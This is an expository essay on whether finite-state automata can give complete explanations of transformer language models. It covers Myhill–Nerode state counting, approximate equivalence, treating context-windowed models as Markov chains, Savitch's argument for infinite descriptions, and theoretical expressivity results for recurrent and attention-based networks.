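# Can finite-state explanations of transformer language models be complete?

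## What would a complete finite-state explanation be?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Its developers know every number inside it and could in principle repeat any of its calculations by hand, but doing so would teach them little about how it behaves on texts that nobody has tried. Researchers therefore look for explanations, meaning simpler descriptions that a person can reason about instead of the network's arithmetic.

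A finite-state explanation describes the network as a machine with a finite set of states and rules for moving between them. The machine reads a text one symbol at a time, and its current state is all it retains of the earlier symbols. Theorists understand such machines unusually well. Moore (2019) remarks in the lecture notes *Automata, languages, and grammars* that we can say precisely which problems they solve, which is far from true of computer programs in general. If two of these machines, with *m* and *n* states, disagree on any input, they disagree on one shorter than *mn* symbols, so a finite search can determine whether they are equivalent. If a language model were a small machine of this kind, an auditor could search its state diagram to find out whether it ever gives a certain answer.

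Whether a finite-state description could capture everything a language model does is partly a mathematical question, but it also depends on what "everything" means.

### How the networks process text

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for the language model Solar Open 2, for example, has 196,608 tokens, according to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). Because the list is finite, the tokens form an alphabet in the mathematical sense, and a text is a string over that alphabet. Given a string, the network computes the probability that each token in the list comes next. To generate text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the network again. It repeats this until it draws a special end token.

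The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in Solar Open 2). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the results of the earlier layers. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. Attention layers move information between positions, using several independent units called heads.

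A head at position *t* computes a query from the vector there and a key from the vector at every position *j* up to and including *t*. Multiplying the query by each key gives a score *s_j* for each position. Softmax then divides each exp(*s_j*) by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to take a weighted sum of value vectors, one from each position, and adds the result to the stream at *t*. After the last layer, another softmax converts the vector at the final position into the next-token probabilities.

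Nothing in this procedure looks like a state handed on from one token to the next. For every new token the heads go back over all the earlier positions, and the stored material they draw on grows with the text. A recurrent network (RNN), an older design, works the other way. It keeps one vector *h* of fixed size and updates it at each symbol. Svete and Cotterell (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, write the simplest version as

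*h_t* = σ(*U h_{t−1}* + *V r(y_t)* + *b*),

where *r(y_t)* is a vector for the new symbol, *U* and *V* are matrices that training has fixed, *b* is a constant vector, and σ is a simple function applied to each number in turn. Whatever the network retains about the text so far has to fit into *h*.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how much different layers store in a model of about seven billion parameters. At 32,000 tokens, one full attention layer stores 512 MiB, and this grows with the length of the text, while one of the paper's recurrent layers stores 1.05 MiB at any length. Storing less makes RNNs worse at copying or looking up something from far back. Partly for that reason, a number of recent models mix the two designs. The Olmo Hybrid model has three recurrent layers for each attention layer, and Solar Open 2 interleaves ordinary attention with a linear variant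 that also works like a recurrence.

Unlike a transformer, an RNN has a part that can naturally be compared to the state of a finite-state machine. A finite-state explanation may still work for transformers, because an explanation can describe what a network does without matching how the network does it.

### Automata and the languages they recognise

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed, finite alphabet. A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, is a machine that decides whether a string belongs to such a set. It consists of a finite set of states, an alphabet, a start state, a subset of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state when the string ends.

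The standard small example is PARITY, the set of strings of 0s and 1s in which the number of 1s is odd. Its automaton handles strings of any length with two states, Even and Odd, and four transitions. It starts in Even and accepts a string if it ends in Odd. A 0 leaves it in the same state, and a 1 moves it to the other state. On the string 1011, it goes from Even to Odd, stays there for the 0, returns to Even and ends in Odd, so it correctly accepts the string, which has three 1s.

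A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly its strings. The DFA can have any finite number of states, but that number can't grow with the length of the strings. The star-free languages are a subset of the regular languages. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) defines them as the languages that can be built from single symbols by union, concatenation and complement, without the star operation, which stands for any number of repetitions. For example, "no two 0s in a row" is star-free because it is the complement of "anything, then 00, then anything". PARITY is regular but not star-free, roughly because its automaton has to count in cycles, which the automaton of a star-free language never has to do.

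A language model has to output a next token or probabilities for all tokens, so an automaton that only accepts or rejects strings is not enough. A Moore machine (named after Edward Moore, not the Moore of the lecture notes) is a finite automaton that gives an output, chosen from a finite set, in each state. If the outputs are tokens, it can represent a model's top choice after every prefix. A probabilistic automaton assigns probabilities to the arrows out of each state and to stopping there, and these add up to 1. The PARITY machine becomes a probabilistic automaton if, in Even, it produces 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and in Odd it produces 0, produces 1 or stops, with probability 1/3 each. It then generates strings at random, and every string it finishes has an odd number of 1s. In this example the prefix determines the state, and the state determines the probabilities of what comes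 next. Some probabilistic automata allow several paths for the same string. An ordinary automaton of this kind can always be converted into an equivalent one with only one path per string, but Svete and Cotterell point out that a probabilistic one sometimes cannot.

### When two prefixes need separate states

In the 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed how to count the states a language requires. Two prefixes, *u* and *v*, can share a state unless there is a continuation *w* for which exactly one of *uw* and *vw* belongs to the language.

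If prefixes *u* and *v* lead a DFA to the same state, then *uw* and *vw* also lead it to the same state for any *w*, so it must accept both or reject both. Two prefixes that some continuation separates therefore cannot share a state. Conversely, we can group prefixes that no continuation separates into classes and use the classes as states, with the symbol *a* leading from the class of *u* to the class of *ua*. So the smallest DFA for a language has exactly one state per class, and a language is regular exactly when the number of classes is finite.

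PARITY has two classes: prefixes with an even number of 1s and prefixes with an odd number. The prefixes 11 and 0110 are in the same class because adding the same continuation to each gives two strings that are both odd or both even. The prefixes 1 and 11 are in different classes because they differ in parity even when nothing is added.

By contrast, no DFA recognises MAJORITY, the set of strings with more 1s than 0s. Adding three 0s to 111 produces a tie, which does not count as a majority, but adding three 0s to 11111 still leaves more 1s than 0s. Any two runs of 1s of different lengths can be distinguished this way, by adding as many 0s as the shorter run has 1s. Each length is therefore in its own class, and there are infinitely many classes. A DFA with a hundred states would have to send two of the first 101 runs (1, 11, 111 and so on) to the same state, and would then misclassify one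 of them after a suitable number of 0s.

Yet MAJORITY is easy to explain. A program can add one to a counter for each 1, subtract one for each 0, and accept the string if the final count is above zero. Moore similarly observes that the smallest automaton for a closely related language, strings with equal numbers of two symbols, is infinite but has a simple finite description. So proving that a network has no finite-state explanation would not prove that nobody can explain it.

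The ranking of the two languages by automata also doesn't carry over to networks. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) notes that MAJORITY is higher than PARITY in the usual hierarchy of languages but easier for transformers to learn, because changing a single symbol always flips the answer for PARITY and seldom does for MAJORITY. What transformers can recognise in principle is a separate question, but *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) lists some theorems on which MAJORITY is again the easier language.

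### Four choices in the word "complete"

An explanation of a network is complete if it agrees with the network on a stated set of inputs, within a stated tolerance, with no unexplained remainder. This definition leaves much open, as a toy case shows.

Suppose a transformer has one layer, exact arithmetic, and one attention head that gives equal weight to every position. The head computes the share of 1s in the string so far. The output layer turns that share into a probability of "yes", which rises with the share and passes one half exactly when the share does, so the network decides MAJORITY. Suppose someone proposes a counter with eleven states, from −5 to +5, as an explanation of this network. The counter starts at 0, goes up one for each 1 and down one for each 0, and stays where it is when a step would take it past either end. It outputs "yes" in the states above 0.

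Whether the explanation is complete depends on which inputs it has to cover. The counter and the network agree on every string of up to ten symbols. Among strings of eleven symbols, they disagree on exactly one, six 1s followed by five 0s. The network computes that 6/11 of the symbols are 1s and outputs "yes". The counter misses the sixth 1, so the five 0s bring it down to 0 and it outputs "no". The explanation would therefore be complete for the yes-or-no outputs of a network with a context window of ten (the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once), but it is false for a network without such a limit.

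Fixing a maximum length makes every language finite, and every finite language is regular, as Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) note in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* They still defend studying strings of unlimited length, because the practical maximum keeps growing and some theoretical limits already show at modest lengths. For example, Adriaensen and Maene trained small transformers to track the state of the two-state PARITY machine on strings of 32 symbols, then tested them on strings of 100. The networks were reliable only on strings shorter than those in training, and over the last ten positions of the long strings they were right 46% of the time, no better than chance. The two-state machine therefore describes those networks well on short strings but badly on long ones. It still describes PARITY perfectly, but an explanation of the networks has to account for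 their mistakes too.

A third possibility is to require the explanation to be right only on typical inputs, but then one has to specify where the inputs come from. For example, the language of correctly balanced strings of opening and closing brackets is not regular. Sin'ya (2020) calculates in *Asymptotic Approximation by Regular Languages* that balanced strings make up a vanishing share of all bracket strings as length increases, so a one-state machine that rejects everything is right about almost every string picked at random. The same machine would be wrong about nearly all computer code, because brackets in code nearly always balance.

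Automata can succeed in this approximate sense on some non-regular problems. Eisman and Ravikumar's *Approximate Recognition of Non-regular Languages by Finite Automata* gives natural examples on which a DFA is right for almost all inputs. But at least one form of approximation fails for MAJORITY. Suppose one automaton accepts only strings with a majority of 1s, another rejects only strings without one, and the remaining strings count as undecided. Eisman and Ravikumar also showed, as Sin'ya reports, that for any fixed level below 100%, no such pair can keep the undecided share under that level at every sufficiently large length.

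Whether a finite-state explanation is complete depends on what it must match and how closely. The counter matches the network's yes-or-no answers on short strings, but not its probabilities. Both 1 and 10110 leave the counter in state +1, but the share of 1s is 1 in the first string and 3/5 in the second, so the network gives them different probabilities. A machine with 66 states, one for each combination of length and number of 1s, can match the probabilities exactly on strings of up to ten symbols.

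Even deciding which strings a real language model accepts requires a convention, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the model could write any string. Researchers choose a cut-off and count a string as accepted if every token in it has a probability above the cut-off. Strobl and colleagues observe that the same model can then generate different languages under different cut-offs. Comparing only the most probable token at each step avoids this problem but ignores nearly all of what the model computes. The strictest standard requires the explanation and the model to give every string the same probability, which Svete and Cotterell call weak equivalence.

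Few people would require an explanation to match the model to the last decimal place, but a test that tolerates small errors can pass an explanation that misses the underlying state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns of 1,000 places each until the board is full. A move is legal as long as its column has room. Tracking the legal moves exactly takes one state for every combination of column heights, or about 10²¹ states. A single-state model that always treats all seven columns as open gets the legal moves right in more than 99% of those states, even though it has no information about the board. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two boards need separate states if some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other. That sequence may be hundreds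 of moves long, in which case testing only the next move will not reveal the difference. The paper proves that getting every next token right amounts to having the whole automaton right, but getting nearly every one right provides no such guarantee.

Allowing a tolerance also makes the sorting into classes ambiguous. Under exact matching, if no continuation separates *u* from *v*, or *v* from *w*, then none separates *u* from *w*. With a 1% tolerance, *u* can match *v* and *v* can match *w* while *u* and *w* are nearly 2% apart. There may then be no unique smallest automaton, and two people could draw different state diagrams for the same network, both within the tolerance.

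**Behaviour or mechanism.** Even if the counter matched the network on every input anyone cared about, it would describe a different process. Overwriting the counter's state after the third symbol changes every later state, but overwriting the network's average at the third position leaves the later averages unchanged, because the head computes each one afresh from the symbols. Svete and Cotterell use the term strong equivalence for agreement in steps as well as results, where the actions by which the two systems produce a string correspond one to one.

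An automaton has trouble meeting this standard as an explanation of any transformer. Adriaensen and Maene note that a transformer has no recurrent connections that could act as a DFA's transition function. At best, its forward pass maps the whole string directly to the resulting state. The automaton's states may then correspond to something inside the network, such as regions of the vector space before the output layer, while its transitions correspond to nothing in particular. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the explanation is for. Predicting the network's answers doesn't require transitions that match its internals, but repairing the network probably does.

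A complete explanation could be allowed any number of states, or only as many as a person can use. With *n* + 1 states, the counter gives the right yes or no on all strings of up to *n* symbols, so a window of 100,000 tokens would take 100,001 states. Nobody would read a list that long, but the rule "up for a 1, down for a 0" covers all of it. For other languages, the number of states grows much faster. To decide whether the twentieth symbol from the end is a 1, a DFA has to keep track of the last twenty symbols, which takes 2²⁰ states, a little over a million, although the task can be described in half a sentence.

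The number of states is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can use an explanation. When Vafa and colleagues turned Manhattan taxi rides into a formal language, each state paired the current intersection with the destination. Their data has 4,580 intersections, which makes just under 21 million states. Printed as a table, that automaton would be useless to a driver, but an ordinary street map contains all the same facts about which turns are possible.

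## Is every deployed language model already a finite-state machine?

There is a short argument that the answer is yes. A deployed model has a finite list of tokens and a context window of fixed length, so only finitely many texts fit in the window. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so the same text always gets the same next-token probabilities. If each of these texts counts as a state, the model is a finite-state machine.

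### Building the machine

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. For a model with a vocabulary of *T* tokens and a window of *K* tokens, the states are all the strings of one to *K* tokens. There are *T* + *T*² + … + *T^K* of these, which is only slightly more than *T^K* when the vocabulary is large. At each step, the chain adds a token to the end of the string with the probability that the network gives that token, and if the window was already full, it drops the oldest token from the front. Every other move has probability zero, so each state has exactly *T* successors.

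Their toy case has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens, which makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. From state 1 the chain can go to 10 or 11, and from 10 to 100 or 101. At 101 the window is full, so adding a 0 drops the first 1 and moves the chain to 010. The transition table has 14 rows and 14 columns, and 28 of its 196 entries are nonzero.

Zekri and colleagues trained a small network on a string of 40 digits, in which each digit is 0 if the three before it add up to an even number and 1 otherwise. They then filled in the table by giving the network every possible context. The network is small enough that the complete table fits on one page. A string that obeys the rule contains at most four of the eight possible three-digit windows (001, for instance, leads to 011, 110, 100 and back to 001), so the table also shows what the network does in windows that never appeared in training.

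The same states also give a Moore machine. The current window and the next token together determine the next window, whether a user typed the token or the software drew it at random. Each window's output is its list of next-token probabilities.

Larger models have the same kind of table, but it is too large to write out. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048, so it has about 10⁹⁶²⁸ states. Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero transitions at about 10⁹⁶³². *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two open-weight Chinese models, gives a vocabulary of 128K tokens and a window of one million. Taking these as exactly 128,000 and 1,000,000, the number of states is about 10 to the power 5,107,210, and each state has 128,000 transitions. Writing out just the number of states, at 3,000 digits to a page, would take about 1,700 pages.

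### Conditions on the software

The argument is about a network together with the software that runs it, and it fails unless that software meets some conditions.

The argument needs a fixed rule for text that outgrows the window, so that nothing outside the window can affect the next step. The rule can be to crop the text, as one line does in the code that *Transformers as Markov processes* examines, or to stop at the limit. Nardo (2023), in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, complains that people tend to treat the deletion of old tokens as a detail, when it shapes the system's behaviour as much as the generation of new ones does.

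The length of the window is partly a setting. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* records that Domyn trained its Edge model on sequences of up to 1,048,576 tokens but recommends a window of 262,144. Raising the limit from the recommended length to the maximum training length leaves the network unchanged but quadruples the exponent in the number of states.

The arithmetic must also be deterministic, so that the same window always gives the same probabilities. The draw from those probabilities can still be random, because the chain already allows for that. Ordinary software does not guarantee deterministic arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order may depend on how many requests the chip is handling at once. DeepSeek's engineers wrote routines that give a token bit-for-bit the same output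 wherever it sits in a batch of requests, but they had to give up a standard matrix library and some common ways of splitting up the work. Without such routines, the probabilities can depend slightly on other users' requests. One could include those requests in the state, but the machine would then describe the server and not just the model.

Recurrent layers need separate treatment, and Zekri and colleagues exclude purely recurrent networks from their result. Raschka counts 69 layers of a recurrent type and 24 attention layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a hybrid model released in November 2026. If the software always recomputes the recurrent memory from the text in the window, the table works as before. If the memory carries over information from text that has left the window, the window alone no longer determines the next step, and the state must also include the memory. That memory is still finite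 as long as each number in it has a fixed number of bits. In Olmo Hybrid, the memory of one recurrent layer takes up 1.05 MiB, or about 8.8 million bits, so it has at most 2 to the power 8.8 million possible contents.

Finally, the model must have no memory outside the window. If it can write files and read them again later, their contents are also part of the state.

### Does the table explain anything?

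The table is complete by the strictest behavioural standard, since it gives every string the same probability as the model does. But filling in a row means running the network on that row's text, so a user learns nothing from the table that they couldn't learn by running the network. The table is also far longer than the model it is supposed to explain. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, a tiny fraction of the number of rows.

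The rows also leave out the regularities that produced them. Zekri and colleagues point out that GPT-3's training text had about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, which is negligible next to 10⁹⁶³² transitions. Training therefore cannot have set each row separately. The network gives sensible probabilities for texts nobody has written because it treats them in some way like other texts, and an explanation should describe how it does so. Even in the toy case, a reader learns more from the rule about odd and even sums than from the fourteen rows.

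Windows can also be the wrong kind of state. Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, illustrates this with a random process that has two states, A and B. In A, a coin toss decides between producing a 0 and staying in A, or producing a 1 and moving to B. In B, the process always produces a 1 and returns to A. The 1s therefore come in blocks of even length, and predicting the next symbol requires only knowing whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. A table for windows of 1,000 symbols has more than 10³⁰¹ rows and is still not exact. If all 1,000 symbols are 1s, the last 0 is outside the window, which therefore doesn't reveal which state the process is in. Such runs are so rare that the table is an excellent approximation. Longer windows improve it only by adding more special cases, and never produce the two-state description.

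One could instead give up exactness for a table of manageable size. Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, use one state per token, so a vocabulary of 100,000 gives only 100,000 states. This lets them prove how many examples a model needs to learn a new word, but it assumes that the next token depends only on the last one, which they acknowledge is usually false in practice.

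Zekri and colleagues use the exact chain to prove that if a model generates for long enough, the probabilities of the different windows settle into a single long-run distribution, whatever the prompt was. Their toy network came close to this distribution in about 300 steps at the usual temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the software spreads probability over the tokens. At a temperature of 2 it took about 30 steps, and at 0.2 a million steps were not enough.

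For a large model, the theorem's bound on the remaining distance shrinks extremely slowly. The bound depends on ε, the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in *K* steps. Each window has *T^K* possible destinations whose probabilities add up to 1, so ε is at most 1/*T^K*. For GPT-3, the bound takes more than 10⁹⁶³⁰ tokens to drop to one half. Real models might settle much sooner, but the theorem does not prove that they do. A long-run distribution can be spread over texts of every kind, so reaching it does not by itself explain why models fall into repetition, although Zekri and colleagues suggest that it does.

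Nardo's account of repetition is more convincing. Suppose GPT-3's window holds 2,048 zeros. The network gives nearly all the probability to another zero. The software adds it and deletes the oldest zero, which leaves the window unchanged. The model is therefore in the same state after 5,000 zeros as it was after 2,048, and it is no more likely to write something else at the 5,000th zero than at the 4,000th. This is a real explanation in terms of states, and it works because it uses only one state from the table.

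### Brains, laptops and Savitch's argument

A common reply is that the argument proves too much. *Where is GPT in the Chomsky Hierarchy?* (2025), an essay on what kinds of language these models can produce, concedes that a finite window limits a model to finitely many contexts but considers this irrelevant. It adds that the same reasoning would make people finite-state machines, because the molecules in a brain can be arranged in only finitely many ways if space has a smallest unit.

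A laptop with sixteen gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits, so the number of possible memory contents has about 41 billion digits, compared with about five million for the number of possible DeepSeek-V4 windows. Programmers explain the laptop by saying that a program sorts lists, and mentioning separately that a very long list will not fit in memory, rather than by listing every possible memory content. Nardo makes a similar point about the chess program Stockfish, whose play depends entirely on the processor, though studying the processor may not be the best way to understand the play.

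The reply shows that language models aren't special in being finite-state, but the limit can still matter. A brain's supposed limit comes from the physics of very small distances, whereas a model's context window is set in a configuration file, and ordinary users run into it when an early instruction drops out of a long conversation.

Walter Savitch's 1993 paper *Why It Might Pay To Assume That Languages Are Infinite* gives a precise reason for leaving such limits out of a description. Linguists treat English as an infinite set of sentences, although people will only produce finitely many. Savitch asked when treating a finite language as infinite makes its description shorter. He calls a finite language whose longest string has *n* symbols essentially infinite if some infinite language contains exactly the same strings of up to *n* symbols and has a shorter description than any description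 of the finite language.

His main example is the set of strings of at most *n* symbols with an odd number of 1s. Without the length limit this is PARITY, and two states are enough. With the limit, an automaton needs at least *n* + 1. While it reads an accepted string of *n* symbols, it passes through *n* + 1 states, including the starting state. If it had only *n* states, it would visit one of them twice. Repeating the symbols between the two visits would then give a longer string that the automaton also accepts, which breaks the limit. For a window of a million tokens, one can either use two states and note the length limit separately, or build the limit into an automaton with more than a million states.

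Dropping the length limit does not always make a description smaller. Savitch also considers strings made of a word, the letter *c* and the same word again. An automaton that handles words of up to *n* symbols must store the first word exactly to check the second, which takes two states for every possible word. For words of up to twenty 0s and 1s, that is over four million states, and an automaton that may also accept longer strings needs just as many. If the second word is the first one written backwards, dropping the limit still does not make automata smaller, but it does make context-free grammars smaller, because their rules can nest one phrase inside another. Whether a finite language is better treated as infinite therefore depends on the kind of description, and Savitch presents the choice as a matter of method rather than a fact about the language. His examples are artificial, and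 he leaves open whether human languages behave the same way.

*Resolving the Infinitude Controversy* reports that linguists still have no firm consensus on whether a language has finitely many words, although most who study sentence structure favour the infinite view.

By Savitch's argument, a short rule plus the window length describes a language model better than a table of every possible window. The rule also still applies if a developer lengthens the window, whereas the table would need a vast number of new rows. But Savitch requires the infinite description, here the rule, to be exactly right on every string up to the limit. The two-state PARITY machine would not meet this requirement for Adriaensen and Maene's small transformers with a window of 100 symbols.

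### What finiteness does settle

The table may be useless as an explanation, but it proves that an exact machine exists. It is therefore a mistake to say that no automaton could match a model that counts majorities or balances brackets. Those languages are not regular when strings can be any length, but a window sets a maximum length, and any language with a maximum string length is regular. *Transformers as Markov processes* finds a milder version of the mistake in a book by Dębowski, who writes that neural networks replaced finite-state processes in computational linguistics. If the conditions on the software hold, the networks are finite-state processes too.

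It is possible in principle to determine what a model will eventually write, although some people claim otherwise. If the software always picks the most probable token, the text from any prompt must either stop or return to a window that it has already been in, after which it repeats forever. Anyone who followed the text to that point would know everything the model will ever write from that prompt. This is because the model is a finite machine. For computer programs in general, there is provably no method that always determines whether a program will ever produce a given output.

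The obstacle is the amount of computation. DeepSeek-V4 could in principle run for as many steps as there are possible windows before repeating one. But that number, *T^K*, is only an upper limit on the size of an exact machine, because two windows can share a state if no continuation distinguishes them.

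## Which languages can these networks recognise in theory?

Every network with a limited context window has an exactly equivalent automaton, so knowing that one exists doesn't help explain how a particular network computes. Theorists therefore drop the limit and consider strings of every length. An automaton that matches the network on all of them also works for every window. If no such automaton exists, the number of states needed must keep growing as the window gets longer. This is because there are only finitely many automata with, say, a thousand states. If a thousand were enough for every window, one of those automata would be correct for infinitely many windows and therefore for all strings.

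The theorems usually treat the network as a recogniser, which reads a string followed by an end marker and computes a yes or no from the vector at the marker. A single set of parameters has to give the right answer for every string. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, justify ignoring the context window by comparing a transformer to a finite automaton, which also has a fixed size and can process inputs of any length. The theorems are about a single forward pass, with no intermediate text written before the answer. They establish what some choice of parameters could do, whether or not training would find it.

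### Recurrent networks

A fixed-precision RNN with *D* units of *k* bits each has at most 2^(*kD*) possible memory states. Its next state depends only on its current state and the next input symbol, so it is a finite automaton and can recognise only regular languages.

Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1992 that RNNs are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a computer program can. Their construction stores a list of unlimited length in one number. To add an item, the network shifts the number's digits one place to the right and writes a new digit at the front. To remove the item, it shifts the digits back. Two such lists can simulate a Turing machine's tape. But every stored item makes the number longer, so no fixed number of bits is enough. The network may also need many more steps after the input ends.

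Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, conclude that both results are correct and that the arithmetic is part of the network under study. They object to treating rounding as a small error added at the end, because it can change which languages a network recognises. Their main example is a simple recurrent layer in which each unit multiplies its old value by one number and adds another. No stack of such layers recognises PARITY if the multipliers are never negative and the arithmetic is ordinary floating-point.

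A single unit fails on PARITY because its update preserves order, so a larger old value never leads to a smaller new one. Each 1 would have to change the value for Even into the value for Odd and vice versa, which reverses their order. But if the same unit uses eight-bit integers that wrap round from 255 to 0, it can add 128 for every 1, and its value alternates between 0 and 128.

Counting is a case in between. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav showed in 2018 that LSTMs, a common type of RNN with an additive memory cell, can count by adding 1 to the cell for one symbol and subtracting 1 for another. This is enough to recognise MAJORITY as long as the count stays exact. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, so further 1s don't change the count. The LSTM counts exactly on strings too short to reach that point, but over strings of unlimited length it is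 a finite automaton with a very large number of states. A count up to *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, so a counter that stays exact at any input length needs precision that grows with the logarithm of that length.

### Hard attention

The argument from the number of bits does not apply to transformers. At fixed precision, the vector at the latest position also has finitely many possible values, but it does not determine the next vector, because the attention heads also draw on all the earlier positions. Showing that finitely many states are enough therefore requires a separate proof.

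Early proofs replaced softmax with simpler rules. In unique hard attention, a head gives all its weight to one position with the highest score. In average hard attention, it divides the weight equally among all positions tied for the highest score. Hahn showed in 2020 that transformers with hard attention cannot recognise PARITY or correctly nested strings of two kinds of brackets. He fixed some of the input symbols so that the heads gave their weight to those and none to most of the others, but the answer to PARITY depends on every symbol.

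For soft attention, the ordinary softmax kind, Hahn proved the weaker result that changing one symbol in a string of length *n* changes the output by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/*n*. The network's margin between yes and no on PARITY therefore has to vanish as strings get longer, though its answers can still be correct. Chiang and Cholak later designed a soft-attention transformer that recognises PARITY. It encodes each position as a fraction of the string's length, and fixed precision cannot represent all of those fractions.

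Other limits come from the theory of circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider circuits better suited to measuring what transformers can do than the traditional hierarchy of automata and grammars, because a transformer also performs a fixed number of steps, each on all positions in parallel. The class AC⁰ contains the languages that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can decide with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the string. It contains neither PARITY nor MAJORITY.

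*The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) explains why transformers with unique hard attention cannot recognise languages outside AC⁰, even with unlimited numerical precision. A position's new vector depends on only two old vectors, its own and the one at the position the head selects. If about *n* different vectors can occur in one layer, about *n*² can occur in the next and *n*⁴ in the one after that. For a fixed number of layers the count stays polynomial, so a circuit of polynomial size can look up every case.

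AC⁰ includes some non-regular languages, such as palindromes, and position encodings can let these networks recognise them. For palindromes, a suitable encoding makes the network treat the positions in the order first, last, second, second from last and so on, which turns *abccba* into *aabbcc*. The network then only has to check that each symbol in an odd place equals the one after it.

Without position encodings, the same count of vectors is finite, because the first layer starts with one vector per symbol of the alphabet, however long the string is, and squaring that number at each layer keeps it finite. Yang, Chiang and Angluin proved in 2024 that such transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, provided that masking restricts each position to information from earlier ones.

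Lin and Barcelo conclude that a program can convert any network of this type into its automaton and then determine whether the network accepts at least one string, or whether two networks agree on every string. But for networks with average hard attention, unlimited precision, and no masking or position encodings, no program can always determine even whether a network accepts at least one string. Such networks can check whether the counts of different symbols in a string satisfy a polynomial equation, and provably no general method can determine whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers.

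### Soft attention at fixed precision

Li and Cotterell (2025) showed in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* that transformers with soft attention, fixed precision, masking and no position encodings recognise exactly the languages that a very small temporal logic can define. A temporal logic treats the positions in a string as moments in time. Formulas in this one can express which symbol is at a position, and can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". The only temporal operator is P, for "past". P*φ* is true at a position if *φ* was true at some earlier position. A string belongs to the language defined by a formula if the formula is true at the end marker.

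The same languages are also the ones whose smallest automaton never returns to a state that it has left. Take the strings over *a*, *b* and *c* that contain an *a*, later a *b* and later still a *c*, possibly with gaps. The formula is P(*c* and P(*b* and P*a*)), and the automaton has four states:

- State 0 (nothing found yet): *a* leads to state 1, and *b* and *c* change nothing.
- State 1 (*a* found): *b* leads to state 2, and *a* and *c* change nothing.
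- State 2 (*a*, then *b* found): *c* leads to state 3, and *a* and *b* change nothing.
- State 3 (all three found in order): no symbol changes anything, and the automaton accepts.

On the string *bacbac*, the states are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3. Three states would be too few, because the shortest continuation that completes the pattern has three symbols after the empty prefix, two after *a*, one after *ab* and none after *abc*. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, these four prefixes must therefore lead to four different states.

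A transformer can do the same job with three rounds of attention, each on all positions at once. In the first round, a head at each position checks for an earlier *a*. In *bacbac*, only the second *b*, at position 4, has one, so a feed-forward layer flags that position as "*b* after *a*". In the second round, the heads check for an earlier position with that flag. Only the second *c*, at position 6, has one, so it is flagged too. In the third round, the head at the end marker finds the flagged *c*, and the network outputs yes. The flags determine the automaton's state after each symbol, but no part of the network computes one state from the previous one.

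Rounding makes the checks harder than they sound. If a head divides its weight equally among *m* matching positions, each gets 1/*m*, which rounds to zero once *m* is large enough. The head's output is then zero, just as it would be if there were no matches. Li and Cotterell solve this with a second head in a later layer, which attends only to positions that hold an *a* and at which the first head correctly detected an earlier *a*. The number of such positions is limited because the first head stops working when there are too many matches, so the second head's weights do not round to zero. If either head finds a match, there was an earlier *a*.

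Suppose a head can cover only one match, and the matches are at positions 1, 3 and 5. The first head outputs 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 at the five positions, and the last two are wrong. Position 3 is the only match with a correct detection, so the second head outputs 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. Together the two heads give 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, which is correct at every position.

The converse also holds. Such a network can do nothing beyond this logic, because every sum it computes reduces to counting up to a fixed limit. The denominator in softmax is a sum of non-negative numbers, so with finitely many values available it can increase only a limited number of times. The weighted sum of value vectors has a limited number of non-zero terms. The operator P can express counting up to any fixed limit. For example, "at least two earlier *a*s" is P(*a* and P*a*). Each possible value of each number in the network therefore has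 a formula that is true exactly at the positions where the number takes that value.

This class is a small part of the star-free languages. It includes the set of strings that begin with *b*, because the first symbol determines membership, but not the set of strings that end in *b*, whose automaton has to switch back and forth between "the last symbol was *b*" and "the last symbol was not *b*". A language model predicts from the position of its latest token, so it has access to that token, but under these assumptions it cannot in general determine the one just before it.

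In the version of unique hard attention that Yang and colleagues study, a head picks the rightmost of several tied positions, so it can find the last symbol. Average hard attention at fixed precision has exactly the same power as soft attention, which is what real transformers use. Of these two simplified models, only unique hard attention overstates what soft attention can do.

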